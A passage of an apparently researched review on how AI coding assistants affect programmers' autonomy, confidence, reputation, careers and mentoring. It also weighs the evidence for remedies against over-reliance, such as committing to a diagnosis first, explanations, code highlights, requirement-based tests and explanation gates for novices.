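| Need | Relief from drudgery | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The developer chooses what to hand over | A deadline or manager leaves no choice |
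| Competence | The developer could do the work and can judge it | The developer can do neither |
| Relatedness | The developer has more time for colleagues | The developer asks the assistant instead of colleagues |

In the Victoria course, deadlines undermined students' sense of autonomy, and working with an AI that seemed to know more than they did undermined their sense of competence. One student had wanted to learn TypeScript because employers use it. Self-determination theory predicts that such a student may start working only to pass, and may eventually see no reason to work at all. Cassee and colleagues think some students moved in that direction. But they chose the theory after noticing the pattern and did not measure motivation, so they have not tested whether the theory explains it. They also have little evidence about relatedness, the sense of connection to others, beyond one student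 who, to save time, asked AI instead of teammates or teachers.

When developers have a choice, they tend to delegate the work they enjoy least. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* cites a survey in which developers were most likely to delegate writing tests and documentation, which they enjoyed least, and least likely to delegate building new features, which they enjoyed most. The Microsoft developers likewise kept the decisions to themselves on tasks they identified with.

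Many developers have limited choice over how much they use AI. Adaptavist, a technology company, surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% used AI more than they needed to in order to meet their employer's expectations, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work. A developer in that position might have to hand over even the work they enjoy to AI.

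Experience gives some protection against losing autonomy and competence, but not against exhaustion. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) contrasts two engineers. Simon Willison, who has been programming for 25 years and chooses his own projects, has kept his autonomy and competence. He can run four agents at once but is worn out by about eleven in the morning. A junior engineer at a San Francisco technology company seems to have lost some of both. The engineer felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions on to the AI, and grieved that a skill built up over years was now available to anyone.

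Developers may also spend the time AI saves them on drudgery doing more work for their employer. Scientific American describes a study of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that tracks how software teams work. With AI, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, but there were signs that they also worked longer hours.

### Feeling productive, capable or like a fraud

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* followed professionals rather than students, surveying them in October 2024 and again six months later. Both times, 84% said that AI had made them more productive. The researchers also asked how AI affected the speed and usefulness of feedback, the mental effort the work took, and the ability to concentrate without interruption. The share who rated at least one of these as worse with AI rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 to about 25 of the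 94 people who answered both times.

The paper's label of "negative" for these people's experience is rather harsh, because it would include someone who got much faster feedback but concentrated slightly less well. On average, people in both surveys still rated all three aspects as better with AI. The only statistically significant change between the surveys was a rise in the rating for feedback. Concentration was the most common complaint. In the first survey, people whose concentration had improved also tended to feel more productive (a correlation of 0.49), but this link was much weaker in the second (0.20), so some people apparently got more done without becoming absorbed in their work.

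Other engineers in the same study felt more capable. They found it easier to pick up new languages and tools, and one said that AI had improved their understanding of new concepts. *AI tools widen gap in junior software engineers' skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports similar gains in a survey of 1,569 developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company. In that survey, 85% of juniors thought AI had improved their understanding of software development, but only 16% of seniors thought juniors fully understood the AI-generated code they submitted. Both groups could be right, since a junior can understand more than before and still not fully understand the code they submit.

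In a 2024 experiment by Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues, described by Cassee and colleagues, 22 students completed three short software engineering tasks using either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group felt no more capable than the other group and was significantly more frustrated. The researchers attributed some self-doubt to the AI's mistakes. The experiment was small, and today's assistants would make far fewer mistakes on short tasks.

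Feeling capable also differs from understanding the code one has written. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this understanding, which they call "code ownership". Their 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, had up to 75 minutes for each of two tasks, one with AI and one without. A language model then wrote questions about the code each person had just produced. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% without it.

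That loss is small relative to the extra work completed. The true loss may be larger, because half the people without AI got every question right and harder questions might have revealed a wider gap. It may also be smaller, because people who had finished more of the task probably had more code to remember. The experiment did not measure whether people felt that the code was theirs. A developer may be able to explain every line and still take no pride in it, or may be responsible for code they neither understand nor care about.

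Psychologists use the term *impostor feelings* for a capable person's belief that they do not deserve their success and that others will find them out. No published study appears to have measured these feelings among programmers who use AI. The closest is probably *Out of Place in My Own Work* (Russo, 2026), based on interviews with 21 software engineers. Russo uses "AI-induced displacement" for the ways AI unsettles engineers' sense of craft, identity and belonging. These include a loss of meaning and changes in how engineers see their profession and how teams recognise each other's work. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

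AI makes impostor feelings harder to recognise. People with these feelings usually succeed through their own ability but credit luck. A programmer who credits an assistant may be partly right. The Victoria student who felt ashamed of relying on AI might have been a good programmer with unreasonable standards, or might have correctly noticed a gap in their knowledge. One way to find out is to try a similar task unaided. A poor result would not settle whether a programmer is good at their job, because the job may no longer require unaided work.

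*Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026), a research proposal, suggests that developers may become testers of generated code and have to rethink their professional identity. Someone who became a programmer because they love writing code may find this much harder than someone who mainly wants to see the finished product.

### Standing among colleagues

Programmers who doubt themselves may also worry about what colleagues think, and one experiment suggests they have reason to. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average than the others did.

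LeadDev reports that the penalty was 6% when the raters believed the AI user was a man and 13% when they believed it was a woman. Men who did not use AI rated women who did as 26% less competent. LeadDev also says that the engineers rated the code 9% worse, but in the researchers' own summary, the 9% refers to the rating of the author's competence. According to Machine Learning Times, all the engineers worked at one company, so the penalty may differ elsewhere. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance result.

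Some penalty for using AI could be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer sees good code from an unknown engineer, who they think is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without AI, strong engineers write code this good 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, so the chance that the author is strong rises from 50% to 67%. With AI, strong engineers produce it 95% of the time and weak ones 85%, so the chance rises only to 53%. Even a reviewer with no grudge against AI users would rate them lower, because their code is weaker evidence of ability. This reasoning cannot justify penalizing women twice as much as men.

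Research outside programming has found similar penalties. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 1,215 people read about imaginary employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got similar help from a colleague. Reif (2024), one of the researchers, explains that observers cannot tell how much of the result came from the worker's own effort and ability. The penalty may also be financial. *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025) found that people reduce pay for workers who use AI, though less readily when a contract makes a cut seem unacceptable.

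Reif suggests that such penalties discourage people from admitting that they use AI or sharing what they have learned about it. A developer who hides their use cannot easily ask a colleague to explain the assistant's code, which could make them even more dependent on it. Hiding it may also be risky, since 37% of developers in Adaptavist's survey feared losing their job if they did not use AI. The penalty may since have shrunk at companies where almost everyone uses AI, because colleagues there will assume that it helped with most code.

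### Fears about the future

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that developers were worried about their careers, again using research by Adaptavist. Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*, reports that nearly half of the 1,000 developers thought AI was making software development a less attractive career. Three in ten said AI was already harming their progress. Their reasons included fewer chances to learn by doing, the shift from writing code to managing agents, and time spent checking AI's work. Hale (2026), in *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*, stresses the fears of junior developers, but these figures cover developers in general.

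A programmer can be sure of their skill and still worry about their career, because they expect employers to need fewer people who have it. But career worry and self-doubt can combine, as they did for some of the 25 computing students interviewed for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirteen said they had been discouraged from pursuing software engineering or development. Two thought AI was already better than a junior developer. Another, who had some background in software engineering, was looking at other fields after finding that AI knew more about programming. One student, an intern, was less worried and argued that software engineering covers too many areas for AI to replace them all.

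The student looking elsewhere had come to see deferring to the assistant as a reason to leave the field. AI may well know more about programming than that student, but that doesn't determine whether an employer would still want to hire them. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study based on interviews with 14 South Korean engineers, gives some grounds for concern, because it found that work once given to juniors was going to senior engineers working with AI.

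Other evidence is more encouraging. DevITJobs, a job board, received 15,729 responses to a survey of the European technology industry. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports that 82% of the IT professionals surveyed still thought learning to code was worthwhile, even though 94% said their workplace used AI tools. A job board for programmers has an interest in that answer, and people already in the profession may be reluctant to call their own training a waste.

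Mid-level engineers may be more at risk than juniors. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of a retreat on the future of software engineering, whose participants thought AI had made juniors more valuable because they become productive sooner. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers hired during the previous decade's boom, some of whom may never have learned the fundamentals. Those engineers may have more professional pride to lose than juniors and be less willing to admit what they don't know.

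## What happens to mentoring when juniors ask the assistant first

Suppose the booking developer takes the broken site to a senior colleague instead of the assistant. The colleague may see the fix at once but first ask what will happen to the appointments already in the database. The developer was already worried about those and now knows the concern was worth raising. The colleague might also describe an earlier change that moved every appointment by an hour, and offer to check the new one before it goes live. The assistant would probably get the site working sooner, but it might give the developer nothing beyond the fix.

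### What a senior gives besides answers

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior and ten senior software engineers in the summer of 2025. One of the seniors taught partly by asking questions, such as why a junior had chosen an approach and what they expected to happen next. This engineer thought AI models agreed with juniors too readily. Anyone can tell an assistant to ask questions before it answers, and the models of late 2026 may do this better. But a junior who just wants the site working can tell it to skip the questions, which is harder to do with a colleague.

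Assistants are good at explaining general practices, such as why databases often store times in a single standard zone, but not a team's own decisions when the reasons weren't recorded. One junior asked people about those decisions because the answer was often "sitting in someone's head". Another used a model trained on the company's sparse documentation. It was good at linking to its sources but sometimes made things up.

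A senior also judges when a junior is ready for harder work. An engineer interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* had done minor tasks carefully until a senior colleague trusted them with harder ones. An assistant could perhaps make part of this judgement, because it receives every question a junior asks it. When Feng and colleagues showed five seniors the prompts juniors had written during a debugging exercise, the seniors drew conclusions about the juniors' skill, and one inferred that a junior felt overwhelmed by the code. The study did not test whether these conclusions were right. Even if an assistant judged a junior correctly, a person would still have to give the junior the harder task.

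Finally, a senior who approves a junior's change shares responsibility for it. If the assistant's fix damages the clinic's records, the developer alone has to explain it to the clinic. A junior in the same study was uncomfortable submitting AI-written code: "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works".

### Learning from a partner and learning from Copilot

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared what programmers learned from a human partner and from Copilot. They gave 19 computing students 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a password manager of about 400 lines. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI. The other seven each worked with Copilot and thought aloud.

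The researchers counted episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. There were 35 per session in the human pairs and 18 with Copilot. Each pair contained two learners, so the figures per person were almost the same, at 17.5 and 18. The pairs still had an advantage whenever both partners learned from the same episode, for example by working out the cause of a bug together.

The pairs often asked each other quick questions, which the Copilot users did not do. But the version of Copilot in the study mainly offered suggestions as people typed, and asking it a question was awkward, so the result is weak evidence of how many questions people ask the assistants of 2026. The pairs also discussed a wider range of subjects, while 84% of the Copilot episodes were about the code itself.

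Episodes with Copilot were more than twice as likely as the pairs' episodes to end with someone accepting a contribution they did not fully understand. The share that ended in real understanding did not differ significantly. About one in eight of the pairs' episodes ended because they got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Programmers could also learn from Copilot without asking it anything. Most of its users forgot the command that saves changes to the database until Copilot suggested it in one function, then realised that other functions needed it too.

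In Saarland University's press release *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, one of the researchers, blames the uncritical acceptance on complacency. The release also states that developers learn less from AI, which goes beyond the evidence because the researchers did not test learning. They also did not report how often the accepted code was wrong, so some of this trust may have been justified. One person labelled the episodes, although four others checked a sample. Someone working alone may also understand a suggestion without saying so.

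The human partners in the study were fellow students, not mentors. Juniors might accept a senior engineer's suggestions with as little scrutiny as they give Copilot's.

### Engineers who ask Claude first

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Claude, the company's AI model, had become the first place they took questions that once went to colleagues. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, but was also asking many more than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 30, with 24 going to Claude, colleagues still get six, a drop of 40% rather than 80%.

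About half of the employees said they worked with their teammates as much as before. Others had less contact with colleagues, and several saw an effect on mentoring. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

Employees also worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. One said people were learning less about how a system works because Claude takes them straight to the problem. A senior engineer usually knew what a good answer should look like from having programmed without AI, and thought a junior would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving.

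Anthropic sells Claude, and its employees did not answer anonymously, so they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. That makes their complaints more believable, but people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The study cannot show how common the loss of mentoring is at other companies, where fewer people may have had easy access to AI in 2025.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, later began holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches to bring engineers back together. Fiona Fung, who leads the team, said that engineers learned a great deal from watching one another work. Even with an excellent assistant to ask, they picked up things from colleagues that they had apparently not thought to ask about.

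Seniors also learn from juniors' questions. If the booking developer asks a colleague how many hours to add to each appointment, the colleague may realise that the developer thinks a time zone is a fixed number of hours. An assistant might notice this too, or might just supply the number. To bring only the revealing questions to a person, the developer would have to know which ones they were. One senior in Feng and colleagues' study had also noticed that when juniors did come with questions, they now reported that something was broken without offering any theory about why.

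### A mentor who is always available

Many juniors never had a patient senior to ask. One junior told Feng and colleagues that the seniors on their team were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. When the same person was an intern, a mentor had remarked that the internet had all the answers, and the intern took this as a complaint about too many questions. A senior in the study had been criticised in an earlier job for bothering more senior engineers, and now took many of those questions to AI. The Microsoft developer who felt embarrassed to ask a more knowledgeable person had a similar reason to value an assistant.

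Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that participants at the retreat on the future of software engineering, many of them senior, thought AI could be an always-available mentor that teaches juniors to program better. Fowler adds that juniors should be sceptical of both AI and human mentors. This is fair, because a senior can confidently pass on outdated habits, and an assistant may give better answers about a new technology than anyone on the team.

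An assistant can also leave more time for conversations that need a person. Two juniors in Feng and colleagues' study said that faster coding let them talk more with coworkers about design questions that had no single right answer. Seniors may also have more time for these conversations if they no longer have to explain basic commands, but they may spend that time reviewing the extra code that AI produces. One senior warned that reviewers could become too exhausted to take in everything they were supposed to check.

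The evidence for AI as a mentor at work consists mostly of such accounts. Some trials have found that students learn more with AI, especially when instructors design how they use it, but those students already had instructors. None of the workplace studies compared the progress of juniors who relied on an assistant with that of juniors who had a human mentor. A good assistant is probably an improvement for a junior who would otherwise have searched the web alone, but the risk is greater for one who would otherwise have asked a good senior.

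### How learners lose their part in the work

Juniors also learn by doing part of a senior's work, and technology can take that part away. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes how this happened in surgery. In a traditional operation, the senior surgeon and the resident, a surgeon in training, work side by side on the patient. The resident takes on harder parts as their skill improves. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do the whole operation alone.

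The surgeon knows that the resident needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. As a result, a resident is lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour operation. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". Surgeons doing what seemed best for each patient was enough to cause this, even if no hospital decided to train residents less.

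Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) draws on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 hospitals. Only a minority of the trainees became competent in robotic surgery, and they did so by bending the usual rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the patient and operated with little supervision. Some sought out senior surgeons who were less skilled with the robot and so less likely to notice their mistakes. These methods gave the residents the practice they needed but left the profession with narrower specialists and too few experts to meet demand.

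Beane describes a similar pattern at an investment bank studied by Callen Anthony. Junior analysts pulled raw reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who used them to value companies. This was quick, but the juniors did not learn how to do valuations. One group ignored the new routine and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that valuations of the same company from different software packages sometimes differed by billions of dollars.

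Unlike residents, junior programmers can practise safely on a project of their own, with an agent to help. But a practice project seldom has thousands of real appointments, receptionists who rely on them, or years of decisions by people who have left. A junior usually needs a job to work on software like that.

### How juniors and seniors see the path to expertise

*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* suggests that software is going through something similar to what happened in surgery. The paper is based on interviews with six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. One senior, a start-up founder, had let many juniors go the previous year and noticed no effect on the company's output. The founder could not think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription. Yet the founder had become an engineer through the same kind of work, writing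 code to order and debugging every day.

A senior at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there still did much the same work as before, with AI added. The researchers suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, but they base this on a comparison of very few people.

Both groups thought that people become experts partly through failure. One senior said that a senior is someone who knows how work should not be done. One student said they lacked this knowledge because they had seen only good examples. Another student got the same grade in two related courses but learned much more in the first, while the second felt like practice in using ChatGPT. This student had at first done assignments without AI, but started using it because classmates who did were getting nearly perfect scores.

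The seniors were less worried, at least for themselves. The founder thought long experience allowed them to judge whether AI's output was right, and that the next generation would lack this ability. Another senior expected a junior to use AI to fill gaps in specialist knowledge, but also wanted to hire people with direct experience and said juniors were getting fewer chances to gain it. A third was hopeful about children who grow up building things with AI, and called today's juniors "a bit in-between".

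The researchers argue that this difference in outlook keeps the problem from being solved, because juniors have no power to change things and seniors, who do, don't fully see what juniors face. But the founder saw the problem clearly, calling it serious and asking who would become the next senior. Money may explain more than perception does, because a company pays to train a junior now and another company may get the benefit.

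Suppose a senior with an agent can finish a task in 30 minutes, while guiding a junior through it takes the senior an hour. Training a junior on 100 such tasks takes 50 extra hours. If the junior would later save the company 200 hours, the training is worthwhile if there is more than a 25% chance that they stay, leaving aside their salary. If a better agent lets the senior finish each task in five minutes, the training takes about 92 extra hours, and the chance has to be above 46%. A company could therefore stop training juniors even if it understood that the industry needs them.

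The interviews cannot show how common this view is among companies, because the researchers found the participants through their own contacts. The juniors had not yet started their careers, so their accounts are mostly about university and provide little evidence of what it is like to have or lack a mentor at work.

### Who gets hired to learn

Juniors who never get hired miss both the work and the mentoring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied US payroll records up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.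 The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

These figures cover many occupations besides programming. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, adds that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. If AI is causing both trends, employers want more of this knowledge but are giving fewer young people the chance to acquire it.

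It is still disputed whether AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that young people lost ground mainly where AI does tasks instead of helping workers with them. The gap also remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it was larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers therefore do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

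Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent US graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The two results can both be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a developer but found work in a shop counts as employed, even though they will not learn to maintain a booking system there.

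## What helps programmers keep their own judgement

Programmers can protect their judgement before they ask the assistant, while they read its answer, after they have the code, or through longer-term learning and practice. Every remedy takes time, and most help only when the assistant is wrong, so they become harder to justify as assistants improve.

Suppose a share *f* of the assistant's changes are faulty, a check catches a share *d* of the faults that would otherwise get through, and each missed fault costs *h* minutes. The check then saves time overall if it takes less than

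*f* × *d* × *h* minutes per change

If 10% of changes are faulty, the check catches half of the faults, and each missed fault takes two hours to fix, then the check is worth up to six minutes of a programmer's time per change. If a better assistant cuts the faulty share to 2%, the check is worth only a little over one minute. But if a missed fault would take 40 hours to fix, perhaps because it corrupts a clinic's records, the check is worth up to 24 minutes even at 2%. Quick checks therefore still make sense for most changes, and slow ones for changes where a fault would take a long time to fix.

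The remedies also differ in how well researchers have tested them:

| When it acts | Remedy | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | Committing to a view first | Experiments outside programming |
| With the answer | Explanations, highlights and live displays | Small experiments with programmers |
| After the answer | Tests based on requirements, independent review | Common practice, but untested as a remedy for deference |
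| While learning | Explaining code before using it | Experiments with novices |
| While learning | Lessons based on an agent's work, practice without AI | Proposals |
| Across a team | Realistic deadlines, lighter review loads, clear accountability | Proposals with some indirect support |

### Committing to a view before asking

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think when making a decision instead of following the first answer they see. Hospitals use checklists and pauses this way to prevent mistaken diagnoses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on people using AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

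Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button, or making their own decision, which they could then revise. These three forcing designs worked about equally well. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
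| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but it did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. If those figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve accuracy only for AIs that were wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 71% to 66%. This is a rough extrapolation from a nutrition task, but it suggests that programmers should not face a forcing step on every request to a good assistant.

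Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoyed effortful thinking did significantly better when the AI was wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 214 people worked with AI plans for writing tasks. Some of the plans contained planted errors. Some people were asked to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others to consider what would happen if a key step changed. Those who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people, those who looked for assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than those who got no questions.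 Asking both kinds of question did not improve results, although people rated the combination as the most helpful. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that asking forcing questions is better than asking none.

The simplest method is for a programmer to write down a diagnosis before asking the assistant. Suppose the developer of the booking site spends five minutes writing down three points. The failures began after a colleague changed the web form, so the form is probably sending times in the wrong format. If so, undoing that change should fix the site. Any fix must leave the times of existing appointments unchanged.

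The assistant then proposes rewriting the server code. Because the note contains a prediction, the developer can test it by undoing the form change on a copy of the site. If the site still fails, the developer's diagnosis was probably wrong, and they have a better reason to follow the assistant. The note is useful even if the assistant is right about the cause, because its third point leads the developer to compare a few old appointments before and after the server change.

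Notes like this would also give programmers a record of how well they would have done alone, which they rarely get from daily use. A developer who was right in one of ten disagreements has good reason to defer more often, while one who was right in six may be underrating their own judgement. None of the experiments described here tested such notes with programmers.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers who are forced to fill in a required box can learn to type meaningless text. It recommends interrupting people only where over-reliance occurs, for example by asking for evidence before they accept a high-risk change. Many developers want similar pauses. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to stop when instructions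 were ambiguous. These preferences do not show whether developers would use the pauses to think.

### Making the answer cheaper to check

An explanation helps a programmer catch a mistake only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Suppose the booking developer would need an hour to find the fault alone and 50 minutes to check the assistant's long account of time zones. The developer will probably skip the check and accept the fix. If the assistant puts a rejected request next to an accepted one and points out the missing time zone, the developer can check this in a minute. The long account might still be worth checking if finding the fault alone would take two days.

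In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, which took more effort to solve alone. They helped more when they were easier to understand. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit because checking the explanations took about as much effort as doing the task itself.

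*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Code is easier to check than many kinds of work because people can run it, but the developer can't learn from running it whether the clinic wanted the change.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested AI explanations with 34 people who knew some Python. Each person reviewed nine proposed changes to real code, and GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. For three changes they saw only the recommendation, for three they also saw its reasons, and for three they saw the reasons plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

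| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |

Participants trusted the AI significantly more when it gave detailed explanations than when it gave only a recommendation, but they did not agree with it significantly more often. They agreed most often when they saw only the reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that details give people more to object to. However, the drop in agreement from 89% to 77% was not statistically significant, and a fault in how the software assigned the changes may have affected the comparison.

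The AI's recommendation matched the project's actual decision every time, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors. One participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting, because they thought its argument contradicted its recommendation. Explanations are supposed to encourage this kind of scrutiny, but here it led to the wrong decision by the project's standard.

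An assistant can also show where it may be mistaken. Language models write code in small pieces called tokens and give each possible token a probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers faulty code from OpenAI's Codex and compared code without highlights, code with the least probable tokens highlighted, and code with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

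Highlighting improbable tokens did not help. A token can be improbable just because there are many acceptable choices, as when the model names a function. In one example, the probability highlights marked the name of a function, while the edit highlights marked a 1 that should have been −1. Participants took 8.6 minutes per task with the edit highlights and 9.6 with the probability highlights. They passed 50% of tests with the edit highlights, 30% with the probability highlights and 38% with no highlights, but these differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

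The edit highlights came from corrections nine other people had made to the same code, so the results show what a display with unusually good information could do. A general tool would have to predict the edits. Highlights may also draw attention away from other faults. On one task, participants could pass the supplied tests by fixing only the highlighted tokens, but their code would still mishandle an unusual input. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted code with this mistake, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether highlights made the mistake more likely.

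An assistant can also express doubt in words. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that people rely less on answers in which a model expresses uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

*Live programming*, in which the editor continuously displays the value of each variable as the program runs, may be more useful because it shows what the code does. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight people who had this display with nine who had to run the code themselves. In one task, they needed code to find the most common pair of letters in a string and choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five AI suggestions were wrong.

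Three people without the display accepted code that handled ties incorrectly. One had relied partly on a code comment that wrongly described the order as alphabetical. In a second task, three people without the display ran out of time before they finished checking. Everyone with the display judged the suggestions correctly in both tasks, but the groups were so small that the differences could easily be due to chance. The approach should still make sense with a much better assistant, because a programmer can check the values at a glance.

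### Checking the code independently

After the assistant has written the code, the most useful tests are based on the requirements rather than the code. The booking developer might test that an appointment at ten o'clock still appears at ten o'clock after the change, and that a July appointment booked in January does not move. Tests written by the assistant may contain the same mistake about the task as its code. In the experiment with hidden defects, many participants chose checks that could not expose the fault.

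Writing a good test might take fifteen minutes, which is too long for a single change if faults are rare and do little harm. But the team can run the same test after every later change to the booking code. Over 50 changes, the time works out to about 18 seconds per change, which is easy to justify even if only 2% of the changes are faulty.

Programmers may need help choosing a check. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that coding tools could support checks that suit the task instead of leaving the choice to the user. For example, a tool that had just merged two tables could show the number of rows before and after, so the user could see whether much of the data had disappeared without having to ask.

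A reviewer is most useful if they know something that neither the assistant nor the developer does. At a clinic, for example, a receptionist may spot a wrong appointment faster than another programmer. A second AI model may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but neither model will know how the clinic enters phone appointments unless someone has told it. The reviewer should read the original request before the assistant's explanation, or they may look only for the problems the assistant mentions.

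Programmers can also ask the assistant to explain its code or argue against it. This is quick, but they may end up relying on the assistant to judge the code as well as write it. If a developer asks for three weaknesses, the assistant can list three whether the code is good or bad, then defend the code just as fluently. A developer who cannot assess either argument is no better able to make a decision than before.

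An experiment with a much older model suggests that hearing more arguments may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people guessed the answer to a question, consulted a language model and then guessed again. Some received the model's arguments for both possible answers. People generally moved towards the model's answer, but there was no evidence that they became more accurate overall. Some did better by questioning the model until it contradicted itself, or by combining several of its replies.

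It is better for the developer to ask the assistant for something they can check. For example, the assistant could suggest an appointment that might break the new code. The developer could then work out the correct result, enter the appointment and see whether the code produces it. The assistant helps to find the test, but its persuasiveness doesn't affect the outcome.

### Learning while the assistant writes the code

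Some tools make learners explain code before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested one such tool, an "Explanation Gate", with 78 novices. They had up to 90 minutes to build a website for choosing courses. One group worked without AI, a second used it freely, and a third had to explain each large piece of AI-generated code before adding it. Another AI model marked the explanations and asked guiding questions until the learner could say why the code worked. The researcher then took AI away from everyone, put a bug in their code and gave them 30 minutes to fix it.

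| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the website | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Fixed the bug without AI | 69% | 23% | 62% |

People who used the gate fixed the bug almost as often as people who had written their own code, and the gate kept most of the benefit of using AI. It added about 16 minutes, and 72% of its users at first called it annoying or an obstacle.

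The gate may have had an unfair advantage, however, because learners had to answer a question about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the website keeps), and the bug later broke those updates. Many of those who fixed it said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A fairer test would use a bug in something the gate's question had not covered. The experiment also tested repair immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether the learners kept the skill.

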